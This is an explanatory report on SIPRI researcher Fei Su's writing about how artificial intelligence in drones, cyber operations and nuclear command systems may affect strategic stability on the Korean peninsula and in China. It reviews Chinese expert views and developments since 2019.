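# Fei Su on Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk in East Asia

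## Who is Fei Su, and what has she written about AI and nuclear weapons?

Fei Su is a researcher on China and the Korean peninsula at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute in Sweden that studies conflict, armaments and arms control. Since 2018 she has also studied the AI–nuclear nexus, which covers the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear forces and in the conventional weapons, sensors and cyber tools that can threaten them. She came to the subject as a regional specialist, and much of her writing on it is about how governments and experts in East Asia see the technology.

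Su earned a bachelor's degree in Korean language and literature at Minzu University of China. According to SIPRI, she then lived and studied in Seoul for three years, earned a master's degree in public administration from Seoul National University, and wrote her dissertation, in Korean, on how the size of government affects corruption in China. She joined SIPRI as a research assistant in March 2015. The website 38 North, which covers North Korean affairs, described her as the institute's representative in Beijing. She was still a Researcher in October 2025, but SIPRI now lists her as a Senior Researcher in its China and Asia Security Programme, so the promotion is probably recent.

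Besides nuclear weapons, Su works on North Korea and China's foreign policy. She has reviewed ten years of Chinese defence budgets for South Asian Voices and co-written SIPRI studies of undersea weapons in the Indo-Pacific and of incidents between navies.

Su's languages matter because some of the evidence is in Korean. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), Su and her co-authors found few publications on AI and nuclear risk, and many of those were Western-centric and abstract. North Korea discloses almost nothing about its military use of AI, but its scientists do publish in Korean. In her 2019 essay, a chapter of Saalman's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), Su cites a paper from the *Kim Il Sung University Journal* on using neural networks to detect intruders in a computer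 network, and another on calibrating a camera against a laser range-finder so that a robot can find its way. She also uses documents from the South Korean defence ministry, a Seoul arms company and Korean think tanks. The robot navigation paper is thin evidence about weapons. It shows that somebody in Pyongyang is working on a technique that a drone could also use, and Su claims little more than that.

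Other contributors to the volume also read such material. Hwang Ji-Hwan, a South Korean political scientist, uses the same university journal in the chapter before Su's. Lora Saalman, the American who edited the volume and studied in Chinese for her doctorate at Tsinghua University, reviewed 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books for her own chapter. Su is unusual because she can work in both Korean and Chinese, so she can follow the North Korean, South Korean and Chinese discussions without waiting for a translation.

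### The SIPRI project

Su's first publications on AI came out of a two-year SIPRI project, "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability and nuclear risk". The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded it through one of eight grants on emerging threats in nuclear security. Saalman and Vincent Boulanin, who studies autonomy in weapons, led the project. They wanted to know how far the nuclear-armed states were including machine learning and autonomy in their military modernisation plans, and whether this would make relations among those states more or less stable.

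The project gathered much of its material at four workshops, held in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing on 6–7 September 2018, Sri Lanka in February 2019 and New York in May 2019. Su was one of four people who led the Stockholm and Beijing meetings. SIPRI held the Beijing workshop with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese research body. More than 35 academics, diplomats, lawyers, soldiers and engineers attended. They came from China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, but none came from North Korea, the subject of half of Su's later essay.

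Participants gave papers and then split into small groups to build crisis scenarios. The Russian International Affairs Council reported a consensus at the meeting that the nuclear powers would soon use the new technologies to modernise their strategic weapons. It also noted that AI in early-warning systems could help by giving commanders more time to decide whether to retaliate, and on what scale.

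Three regional volumes followed. Boulanin edited the Euro-Atlantic volume (May 2019), Saalman the East Asian volume (October 2019), and Petr Topychkanov, a Russian arms control specialist, the South Asian volume (2020). SIPRI published the final report in June 2020, having first announced it for autumn 2019. The division by region reflects the project's main hypothesis, that military AI will affect stability differently in different places. The size of the arsenals, geography, the speed at which each side adopts the technology and the maturity of the relationship between the rivals all matter. The final report covers eight nuclear-armed states and leaves out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

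### Who wrote what

Four publications carry most of Su's work on the subject, and two more belong beside them. Only the first is hers alone.

"Military developments in artificial intelligence and their impact on the Korean peninsula" (2019) is a six-page essay by Su, published as chapter 6 of Saalman's volume. It appears under the name Su Fei because the volume prints East Asian names with the family name first. Su looks at drones and cyber operations in the two Koreas and judges that, for now, technical constraints limit AI's effect on nuclear risk there. Thirteen experts from East Asia, Russia and the United States contributed to the volume, most of them reworking what they had presented in Beijing, and each is responsible only for his or her own chapter.

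The final report of 2020 has five authors: Boulanin, Saalman, Topychkanov, Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson, then a research assistant at SIPRI. SIPRI called Boulanin the lead author when it announced the report. The chapters carry no bylines, so their claims have to be treated as the joint view of all five. This includes the part on North Korea, which has a table of the universities there that study AI. That part is very close to Su's 2019 essay, but nothing in the report supports crediting it to her alone.

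Su then wrote two surveys of Chinese-language literature with Jingdong Yuan, a specialist in Chinese security policy. The European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, published both. The first, from December 2022, covers how emerging technologies in general affect nuclear risk. The second, from November 2023, covers only AI in nuclear command, force structure and decision-making, and is more important for this report. An opinion in either survey may belong to a Chinese officer or professor whose views Su and Yuan are reporting, but the recommendations to China are Su and Yuan's own.

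In 2025 Su was first author of two publications, both produced with funding from the German Federal Foreign Office. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), published in March, argued that governments need to go beyond the principle of a "human in the loop", under which a person, not a machine, makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), published in October, covered the subject at greater length. Wilfred Wan directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, and Vladislav Chernavskikh works in it; Saalman was the third of the October report's four authors. Neither publication lists its authors alphabetically, which suggests that Su had the leading role, but neither identifies who wrote which parts.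 Even the translations from Chinese in the October report could be Su's or Saalman's.

### The concepts behind the work

Strategic stability is the common theme of these publications, and SIPRI's authors have defined it in two ways. Saalman's volume uses a definition from Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, in which stability exists when countries are confident that no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. Boulanin and colleagues keep this definition and add one from Edward Warner, an American defence official, in which nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). By October 2025, Su and colleagues were using only Warner's definition.

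The two definitions usually agree, since a state that doubts its deterrent has a reason to build more weapons or to fire them early. But Podvig's centers on a state's confidence in its deterrent, which can weaken before any new weapon works. A government that merely suspects its rival of a breakthrough in AI has already lost some of that confidence.

This confidence is mainly about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Countries with small arsenals often protect them by putting missiles on vehicles and moving them around. China does this, and in Saalman's volume Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, explains why AI worries people there. The United States might use AI to work out the deployment rules, routes and launch sites of China's mobile missiles from reconnaissance data. China's deterrent depends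 on what Li calls "first-strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker can never be sure of having destroyed everything, and the missiles would no longer deter if that doubt were removed.

An example with invented numbers shows how sharply better tracking can reduce the chance that any launchers survive an attack. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent, and few leaders would risk losing a city for a less than 1 per cent chance of destroying every launcher. If better tracking raises the attacker's chance to 99 per cent per launcher, the chance of a survivor drops to about 40 per cent. Assuming independence also overstates the defender's chances, because a program that had learned the pattern behind the deployments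 would tend to find many launchers the same way, making the attacker more likely to destroy them all.

A country that fears this outcome may build more missiles or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. Launching on warning protects the missiles but leaves less time to recognise a false alarm.

Militaries search for launchers and submarines through intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), using satellites, aircraft, drones and underwater sensors. A country under threat also needs ISR to see an attack coming. This is one reason why the effect of better AI image analysis on stability depends largely on who has it and what they are looking for.

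Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems leaders use to receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. Su and colleagues identify three areas of NC3 where AI could be used: strategic warning, weapons targeting, and decision support, such as sorting data and recommending actions. They also point out that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to command-and-control software and applications, whereas the American definition includes the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. A promise about AI "in NC3" could therefore cover different things in Beijing and Washington.

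SIPRI's authors also define nuclear weapon systems broadly, counting command systems, early warning, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance as well as warheads and missiles. They treat long-range precision missiles, armed drones and missile defences as relevant non-nuclear weapons. This broad scope explains why so much of an essay on nuclear risk is about South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons.

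Writers often confuse machine learning with autonomy. Machine learning is a way of making software in which the program derives its rules from examples, whereas older programs follow rules written by a person. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input by responding to its surroundings. Boulanin and colleagues note that autonomous systems existed long before the recent advances in machine learning, which have made them more capable. For example, an air-defence battery that fires according to hand-written rules is autonomous but doesn't use machine learning. Machine learning can also be used without giving a program the power to act, as when it learns to pick out missile launchers in satellite photographs and passes its findings to an analyst.

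Machine learning and autonomy bring different dangers. A machine learning system depends on its examples, and Su and her colleagues record a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to learn from. With autonomy, the danger is that no person can catch an error before it has consequences. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

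## How could AI raise or lower nuclear risk, on the Korean peninsula and beyond?

When Su wrote in 2019, she had no evidence that either Korea was automating anything like the warning system Petrov supervised. But both were working on drones and cyber operations, and in her chapter of Saalman's volume she considers how AI in those fields could indirectly affect nuclear weapons.

South Korea had more public military AI projects. In 2017 its army announced a unit called Dronebot Jeontudan to operate aerial drones and ground robots. In 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) agreed to work with the arms company Hanwha Systems on four projects covering navigation for large unmanned submarines, command systems, aviation training, and object-tracking software. The army opened an AI research centre at the start of 2019. Most of this is a record of plans and gives little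 evidence of how well anything worked.

Su's evidence on North Korea comes partly from university research. Besides the papers on network intrusion and camera calibration, she cites a 2018 report from Kim Il Sung University on neural networks for mobile robots. She also gives two estimates of the country's drone fleet, 300 from a 2016 United Nations report and 1,000 from South Korean experts in 2017. Outsiders whose counts differed by a factor of three probably knew little about the drones' software. One of the firmest facts in the essay comes from the wreckage of a North Korean drone found in the South in 2017, which had no autonomous landing guidance.

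### From drones and hacking to nuclear weapons

Su's first concern is that a nuclear-armed state could put a warhead on an aerial or underwater drone instead of an intercontinental missile. She thought North Korea was unlikely to do this in the near future, because the technology was difficult and sanctions kept out components even when the regime had stolen the money to buy them. That forecast now looks too confident, since North Korea was at least pursuing such a weapon within four years of the essay. In March 2023 its state media announced tests of Haeil, an underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead. South Korea's military thought the claims were exaggerated, and there is no public proof that Haeil works as described or steers itself.

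Boulanin and colleagues report that the experts they consulted did not expect North Korea's capabilities to change nuclear deterrence relations. The experts were more worried that a malfunction or hacking could cause a loss of control over an armed drone.

In Su's next case, by contrast, South Korean drones threaten North Korean weapons. She writes that the Dronebot unit's main purpose is reconnaissance of the North's nuclear and missile sites, and that it could also launch swarm attacks in a conflict. Depending on how well it performs, she says, the unit could undermine the North's nuclear deterrent. She doesn't say how Pyongyang would respond, so the crisis described below is inference.

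Suppose a clash on the border kills several soldiers, and South Korea sends drones north to watch the roads out of the missile bases. AI's only role is to let it watch more roads than its pilots and analysts could cover alone. Seoul only wants early warning of a launch, but North Korean radar operators who detect some of the drones can't tell whether they carry cameras or explosives. If the North keeps its launchers in tunnels, an attack could trap them there. If it drives them out, the drones will detect them, and the movement will look to Seoul and Washington like preparation to fire. Some officers there will argue for destroying the launchers first. Kim Jong Un can guess this, and he might let field commanders fire on their own authority, or use a weapon early for fear of losing it.

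There are good reasons to doubt that things would go this far. A small drone can wreck a truck but not a tunnel, and the North could shoot the drones down. Because no pilot dies, both sides can let such an incident pass. Boulanin and colleagues recall that China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it about a week later, with no serious damage to relations. The drones might even calm the crisis. Su writes that South Korea is interested in unmanned systems partly because better surveillance of the mountains could reduce miscalculation, and pictures of launchers still in their garages would give Seoul a reason to wait. But the North would have to believe that the drones were only there for surveillance, which is hard when the same unit also trains to attack.

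Hacking lets North Korea reach the United States itself, and Su writes that AI could help its hackers find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. If they used one to compromise American NC3, Su argues, US extended deterrence on behalf of South Korea might lose its effectiveness. This argument skips some steps, because American nuclear forces don't depend on a single computer system, and a secret breach would not by itself make Seoul doubt its ally. The more direct danger is that Pyongyang, knowing about the breach, would overestimate how far it could delay an American response and take risks it would otherwise avoid.

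The United States has discussed cyberattacks of its own, known as "left of launch" operations, which would disable North Korean missiles before they leave the ground. Su mentions the idea briefly and says the cyber side of deterrence needs more thought. The United States can't easily prove it has this ability, because revealing the flaw it relies on would let North Korea fix it. North Korea therefore has to guess whether its missiles will work, and that doubt alone can weaken strategic stability.

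Su judged that technical constraints still limited the nuclear risk, but warned that either country might leap ahead. She also warned that dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, could spread to North Korea and strengthen its forces. In the chapter before hers, Hwang expected the North to develop machine learning and apply it to military affairs "in the near future".

### Why the same technology can steady or unsettle deterrence

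In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues, including Su, listed several ways AI could make nuclear-armed states feel safer. Better early warning would give leaders a clearer picture in a crisis. Software that predicts when equipment will fail could prevent accidents, and better image analysis could help inspectors check that states are complying with arms control treaties.

AI's effect on nuclear risk depends on who has it. Advances by a dominant power can alarm a weaker rival. But if the weaker side improves its own forces, both may again be vulnerable to retaliation, which, according to deterrence theory, makes a first strike less tempting. By this reasoning, North Korea might be less likely to fire its missiles in a panic if they were better protected. This would not reassure South Korea, which would face a more secure nuclear-armed neighbour and might expect more provocations.

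The report casts doubt on the popular fear that swarms of cheap underwater drones will make missile submarines easy to find. Seawater muffles and distorts the signals sensors need, and the oceans are very large. Drones could still monitor the narrow passages submarines use to reach open water, which is a bigger worry for countries with only a few submarines.

Mere suspicion of a rival's progress can unsettle a government, and with AI such suspicion is hard to dispel because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show how good an algorithm is. Boulanin and colleagues write that the government might respond by rushing its own AI into service with lower safety standards, building more warheads, abandoning a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or putting its forces on higher alert. It might also automate the decision to retaliate. They thought this unlikely in the major powers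 but could imagine North Korea being tempted to do it to deter an attack on its leadership.

North Korea has since moved in that direction, at least in law. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces. The law doesn't mention AI, and the strike could just as well depend on officers following standing orders. The threat deters enemies equally well either way, if they believe it.

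### Accidents, misreadings and misuse

Many of the accidents in the 2020 report involve people supervising machines badly. Operators may trust a system so much that they stop checking it. They may trust it too little, which is how the report explains the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Or they may be so far removed from the system's workings that they can't take over in time, as happened when American Patriot missile batteries hit friendly aircraft in 2003.

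The experts at SIPRI's workshops disagreed about whether a modern version of the 1983 false alarm could lead to war. A Russian participant said that such alarms "happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert check them against several independent systems. Others replied that an insecure state might skip these checks, and they repeatedly named North Korea. But North Korea reportedly had no early-warning system and no nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch, so this kind of accident seemed unlikely there except in a deep crisis or a war.

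The risk of misreading another state's drone seems more relevant to Korea. In a scenario from the workshops, Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object, and Russia puts its forces on alert. American forces see this and do the same. The object is a drone that a US ally has lost control of without telling anyone. South Korea is also a US ally, and one of the KAIST–Hanwha projects was navigation for large unmanned submarines. The report does not make that connection, but it warns that non-nuclear allies in East Asia can affect escalation.

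Some participants also worried about deception, such as a fake video of American forces going on nuclear alert. Boulanin and colleagues thought that intelligence services would probably expose the fake before anyone fired, though it could cause a few tense hours. They also doubted that a government would launch a preventive strike because a program trained on simulations had predicted an attack. Workshop participants found it more plausible that a state like North Korea would rely more on nuclear weapons because AI had widened its disadvantage in conventional weapons.

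The report concludes that, in the geopolitical conditions of 2020, AI alone was unlikely to trigger nuclear use. Several things would have to go wrong together, and political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much as AI. This is persuasive but settles little, because wars rarely have a single cause. The report doesn't estimate how much AI adds to the danger once a crisis has begun, which would be more useful to know.

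Its section on North Korea adds some detail to Su's essay. The country had created 85 new departments at 37 universities, in subjects including robotics and information security. Its go-playing program, Eunbyul, had won international computer tournaments six times. But sanctions restricted its access to hardware, and its isolation from the internet made it hard to collect training data. The paper found no public evidence of machine learning or autonomy in North Korea's nuclear forces.

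Even so, the report treats articles in North Korean technical journals as evidence of military applications, because the state strictly controls research on advanced technology. That goes too far, since state control makes it easy for the army to use a professor's work but doesn't show that it has done so. In the report's table on AI in the North Korean nuclear deterrent, the entry for reconnaissance is based on research into mobile robots. The entry for command and control cites a working unit in an intelligence agency, but the column for what is known about the unit's use of AI is empty.

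### The evidence since 2019

North Korea no longer hides its interest in military AI. According to state media reports cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026), Kim ordered mass production of suicide drones in November 2024, watched tests of AI-equipped versions in March 2025, and called AI a top priority in weapons modernisation that September. In October 2026 he attended an exhibition that included a tailless stealth drone. South Korean intelligence says North Korea has also sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024, where they have gained experience of drone warfare. These developments came after Su's essay and weaken her argument that technological limits would hold the North back.

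The drones on display looked like weapons for a conventional war. Analysts told AsiaOne that the mock targets resembled South Korean howitzers, American-type tanks and radar vehicles. A drone that destroys radars could still affect nuclear risk, because it would leave South Korea and the United States with less warning of a missile attack.

All of this happened during a border crisis. *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (ABC News, 2026) reports that landmine blasts in September wounded three South Korean soldiers, and that the North fired about ten short-range ballistic missiles on the day Kim visited the exhibition. South Korea and the United States were holding an air exercise with fighters, helicopters and drones at the time.

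South Korea has also expanded its drone forces, creating a Drone Operations Command in September 2023 after North Korean drones crossed the border in December 2022. In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang to drop leaflets, and said it had put artillery units near the border on standby to fire. That reaction was dangerous but conventional, and it doesn't show how Pyongyang would respond to drones over its missile bases. There is also little public evidence that South Korean drones could find and destroy enough launchers to threaten North Korea's nuclear deterrent.

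Su's warning about dual-use AI has held up best. According to AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026), the South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had set up software for running AI models on its own computers. The group also had tools for building AI agents and searching documents. Hackers who download an already trained model don't need to collect training data, which was one of the obstacles described in 2020. Sanctions on hardware do little to stop a download, although running large models still takes powerful chips.

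In May 2026, Google identified an attack on an unknown, or zero-day, flaw and said it believed criminals had developed the attack with AI, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. North Korea was not behind that attack, but Google also saw "significant interest" among North Korean-linked hackers in using AI for the same purpose, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. The first step in Su's argument about NC3, using AI to find zero-day flaws, has therefore become realistic, but neither report shows the next step, a North Korean break-in to American nuclear command systems.

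Su mentions AI-based command systems but doesn't discuss how they might affect a crisis. Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer address this in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, which SIPRI published in June 2025. They examine decision-support systems, which organise information, predict events or recommend actions. Such a system can contribute to a nuclear war without any connection to nuclear weapons. If it wrongly predicts an imminent enemy attack, and a general has neither the time nor the knowledge to question it, he still makes the decision, but on bad advice. Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI is much better at predicting where a missile will land than at working out what an enemy intends, which matters most in a crisis.

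Drones and precise conventional weapons worry some countries more than others because nuclear arsenals differ in size and variety. Large, varied arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term, because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, silos and air bases at the same time. Smaller forces such as North Korea's may become more vulnerable. In the earlier invented example, a country with 10 launchers instead of 50 would have only about a 65 per cent chance of keeping at least one, even before the attacker's tracking improved.

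The war in Ukraine is the nearest thing to a real test of whether AI-enabled attacks on nuclear forces lead to nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerial attacks that could justify nuclear use. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, but it has thousands of warheads and could lose some bombers and still retaliate. North Korea has much less to spare, so Russian restraint is weak evidence of how Kim would behave.

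Open sources can show what North Korea wants and, less reliably, what it is trying to build, but they are poor evidence of how well its AI works. ABC News cautions that no independent journalists attended the drone exhibition and that nobody could verify the official photographs. AsiaOne says that Genians' findings could not be verified either. Photographs of a drone can't show whether it picks its own targets or follows a programmed route. A captured or crashed drone would be far better evidence, as it was in 2017. There is no comparable physical evidence about AI in North Korea's nuclear command, and the lack of public evidence could mean either that no such system exists or that the regime has kept it secret.

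## What do Chinese officials and experts say about AI in nuclear forces?

Chinese officers, engineers and academics write a great deal about military AI, but mostly about what the United States and other rivals are doing with it. Little of their work describes China's own nuclear forces. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan 2023) collects passages from this literature and from official documents, in Chinese and in English translation, and adds short comments.

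The European Leadership Network commissioned the survey as one of four, with the others covering French, Russian and British thinking. The study ends with recommendations to China and was funded by a rival government, through the US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. But anyone who reads Chinese can check the translations against the originals.

Su and Yuan don't say how many publications they searched or how they chose among them, so their survey can show that someone in China holds a view but not how common it is. They say parts of the survey are incomplete because open sources are lacking, and warn that the published literature may misstate or exaggerate official thinking. Some of the ideas originated outside China. Two military analysts take their list of nuclear uses for AI from a 2019 article by James Johnson in the English-language *Journal of Cyber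 Policy*, so the list shows what Chinese officers read but isn't evidence of what China has deployed.

### The official line

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its defence priorities were command and decision-making, war-gaming and equipment. The government wanted to reach the 2030 goal through military-civil fusion, its policy of sharing technology, data and talent between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping had become chair of a new committee on the policy that January.

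China's armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentised warfare" (智能化战争), in which AI shapes weapons, command and decisions. Su and Yuan found the word for "intelligentised" in China's 2015 defence white paper, but the official English version translated it as "smart", so anyone following Chinese doctrine only in English could easily have missed it. The full phrase appeared in the 2019 white paper.

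Nuclear weapons hardly appear in these documents. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found that the 2017 plan mentions nuclear matters only briefly, in connection with security at nuclear power plants. In a December 2021 position paper, China's foreign ministry called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. The ministry didn't specify whether these systems included nuclear weapons, and Su and Yuan are right not to treat this as a promise to keep a human in the loop in nuclear command.

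They also judge that China is unlikely to propose limits on developing military AI, because it is adopting the technology so quickly. They note that China urges everyone to develop military AI responsibly but has never defined what that means.

In 2018 China proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that, Boulanin and colleagues report, covered only weapons with all five of the features it listed. The features included that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and that it would kill regardless of conditions or targets. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely restrict them. Critics thought the definition would legitimise most of the autonomous weapons that states were likely to build.

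China may still accept limits on military uses of new technology, which is compatible with Su and Yuan's judgement about development. Li Chijiang, an author in the survey, writes that Chinese diplomats in Geneva have repeatedly asked for a scientific body to review such uses, and for preventive restrictions or bans where necessary. Another passage cites unofficial reports that China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that would exempt research and development.

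### What the experts propose and fear

Chinese experts discuss AI in almost every part of a nuclear force. In a missile journal in 2020, Wu Xiaolong and two colleagues wrote that AI could support intelligence analysis and decision-making, improve command and control, and give launchers more autonomy. They thought such launchers were technically feasible, but saw unreliability, legal and moral objections, and the military's lack of trust as obstacles. In 2022, Han Hongtao also discussed software to forecast how an opponent would produce and deploy its nuclear weapons, and communication networks that repair themselves after an attack.

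Luo Xi pointed out in 2019 that the same tools would help an attacker. Autonomous software could search an enemy's nuclear command system for flaws while hiding its own, which would give the more advanced country a large advantage if it struck first.

Many of the risks these writers name also appear in Western work. Wu and colleagues argue that people won't trust an instruction if the system can't explain it. Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting worry that faster reconnaissance will leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Several authors fear poisoned training data. An image program learns to recognise missile launchers from labelled photographs, so an enemy who adds wrongly labelled ones can make it confuse launchers with lorries. An ordinary convoy could then look like preparation for an attack.

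Chinese experts who warn about the risks of AI in nuclear forces don't always advise against using it. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing warned in 2021 that people would find it hard to stop a false alarm from an intelligent early-warning system. In the same article, they called AI the only way for the main nuclear powers to improve their nuclear intelligence work and gain an advantage.

There is more agreement about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and Yuan see a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some officers that AI should only assist at the strategic level, with people making the final decision. Their footnote points to a single article from April 2019 in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper. Other passages in the survey support the claim better. For example, Long Kun and Xu Nengwu wanted the nuclear powers to sign agreements that would keep AI out of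 nuclear command systems entirely.

The two authors also give a political reason to expect human control. The Communist Party insists on complete command of the armed forces, so its leaders are unlikely to let a machine make their most important military decision. This argument is persuasive about the final order, but Party control wouldn't stop leaders from relying on a machine's warning or advice.

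Deep Green, an American project that Chinese officers have studied, was meant to predict an enemy's next moves and generate several plans, as a chess computer does. One Chinese account in the survey says the commander would choose the best plan without having to care about the details of each. A human would still decide, but the program would have a lot of influence because it wrote all the options. Boulanin and colleagues list a Chinese command system, for joint operations in general, that drew on a study of Deep Green. Chinese writing about American programmes can therefore sometimes be a clue to Chinese plans.

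### Would enough missiles survive?

The experts disagree most about second-strike capability. One group thinks that AI-enabled ISR will endanger it. Chen, Ge and Song worry, as Li Xiang did in 2019, that an advanced country could track down mobile launchers and might then hope to eliminate an opponent's nuclear force in a single strike. Zhang Dongdong wrote in 2022 that some states would seek this ability even with no intention of attacking, because it would strengthen their bargaining position.

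Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argue that AI is dangerous even if it doesn't make a disarming strike possible, because it makes retaliation less credible. They expect this to lead to more pressure to fire first and an arms race in which countries deploy unsafe AI, much as the 2020 report warned.

Modest improvements could matter a lot, because a retaliating missile has to survive the attack and then get past missile defences. In an invented example, a country has 100 missiles, a fifth of them survive, and half of the survivors get through, so on average 10 reach their targets. If AI halves both fractions, the average falls to 2.5.

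The other group thinks AI will hardly change the ability of nuclear weapons to survive an attack or get past defences. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong accepted in 2020 that AI could in theory improve the search for nuclear weapons, but said it was "not so simple" in reality. They expected AI's strategic effects to remain mainly in conventional war. Cai and Dai said that data for locating nuclear weapons is scarce and difficult to analyse. They argued that enough weapons would survive to inflict unacceptable losses, so no major power would have a motive to strike first. Su and Yuan add that nuclear powers put great effort into hardening, hiding and duplicating their forces.

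The invented example can also support this view. An average of 2.5 missiles could still mean two or three destroyed cities, and the attacker couldn't rule out a higher number.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. One mainly asks whether enough missiles would survive, and the other whether leaders would still believe that they would, so both could be right. Some authors appear on both sides. Saalman cites the same Tsinghua researchers for the claim that instability caused by AI is "not completely unsolvable", since a country can strengthen its silos. Cai and Dai doubt that AI threatens the second strike but still fear misjudgement in a crisis. None of the passages in the survey includes a trial or calculation of how much AI improves tracking, so they can't settle whether enough missiles would survive.

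China's nuclear build-up has changed the basis of this argument. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues described the arsenal as "modestly expanding". SIPRI has since reported new deployments of Chinese warheads in 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026) gives SIPRI's estimate of about 620 Chinese warheads and says China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields by January 2026.

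A bigger force helps the optimists' case. But silos don't move, so nobody needs AI to track them, and their missiles are safest if China launches them on warning of an attack, which would make early warning more important. Boulanin and colleagues found Chinese technical writers worrying that their warning systems would miss a real attack, whereas many authors in the 2023 survey worry about false alarms. Fear of missing an attack gives China a reason to use AI in early warning, and a promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision would not rule that out.

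### Data, chips and weapons

The survey reports two obstacles to China's plans: a shortage of training data and dependence on American technology. Zhao Wei and two colleagues wrote in 2022 that command software had few examples to learn from, and that those examples lacked labels showing which judgement was correct. They said no one had tested the programs against data from real combat. They proposed producing the missing data with online war games, through military-civil fusion. Other authors wanted China to train or recruit more top researchers.

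This is compatible with the 2020 report, in which Boulanin and colleagues repeat a description of China as the "Saudi Arabia" of data. They cite an estimate by the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that the country would hold 20 per cent of the world's data by 2020. China can have vast records of civilian life and almost none of nuclear crises. Civilian data could help a program recognise vehicles or faces, but it would be much less useful for teaching the program to judge whether an enemy is about to attack.

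The 2020 report makes stronger claims than the survey about what China already has. It calls military AI "an operational reality" there and considers it likely that AI will play a role in the future nuclear arsenal, though it acknowledges that no official source confirms this. The text lists the GJ-11 stealth drone and the CJ-10 cruise missile among the "most indisputable cases" of systems that use AI or are likely to, but the report's own table gives AI use in both as "no or unclear". The DF-ZF, a hypersonic glide vehicle that manoeuvres on its way to a target, is a better example because it reportedly uses machine learning for guidance. Even so, software that steers a missile is very different from software that advises on whether to launch it.

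### What has changed since the survey

The biggest change came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi thereby endorsed, for nuclear weapons specifically, the principle that Su and Yuan had found among experts but not in the 2021 position paper. The statement doesn't cover early warning or advice to leaders, it provides no way to check compliance, and little has followed from it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) faults the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with China on nuclear weapons.

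In its arms control white paper of 27 November 2025, China returned to its 2021 wording, calling for human control of "relevant" weapon systems. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. But the white paper doesn't withdraw the 2024 commitment, and a general statement about military AI can include nuclear weapons without naming them. It would be more worrying if China refused to repeat the commitment when asked.

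Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai is more positive about the white paper in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025). He notes that it was the first to devote a chapter to security governance in space, cyberspace and AI, and expects China to become more active on arms control. He also reports Beijing's view that the unilateralism of certain countries, rather than the technology itself, makes the world less safe. China will therefore probably ask other countries to change their behaviour before it limits its own programmes.

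Su and Yuan's judgement about limits on development has held up fairly well. China told a UN committee in October 2025 that countries should show restraint in developing AI weapons, but it set no limit. It has also declined to endorse the declarations of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI.

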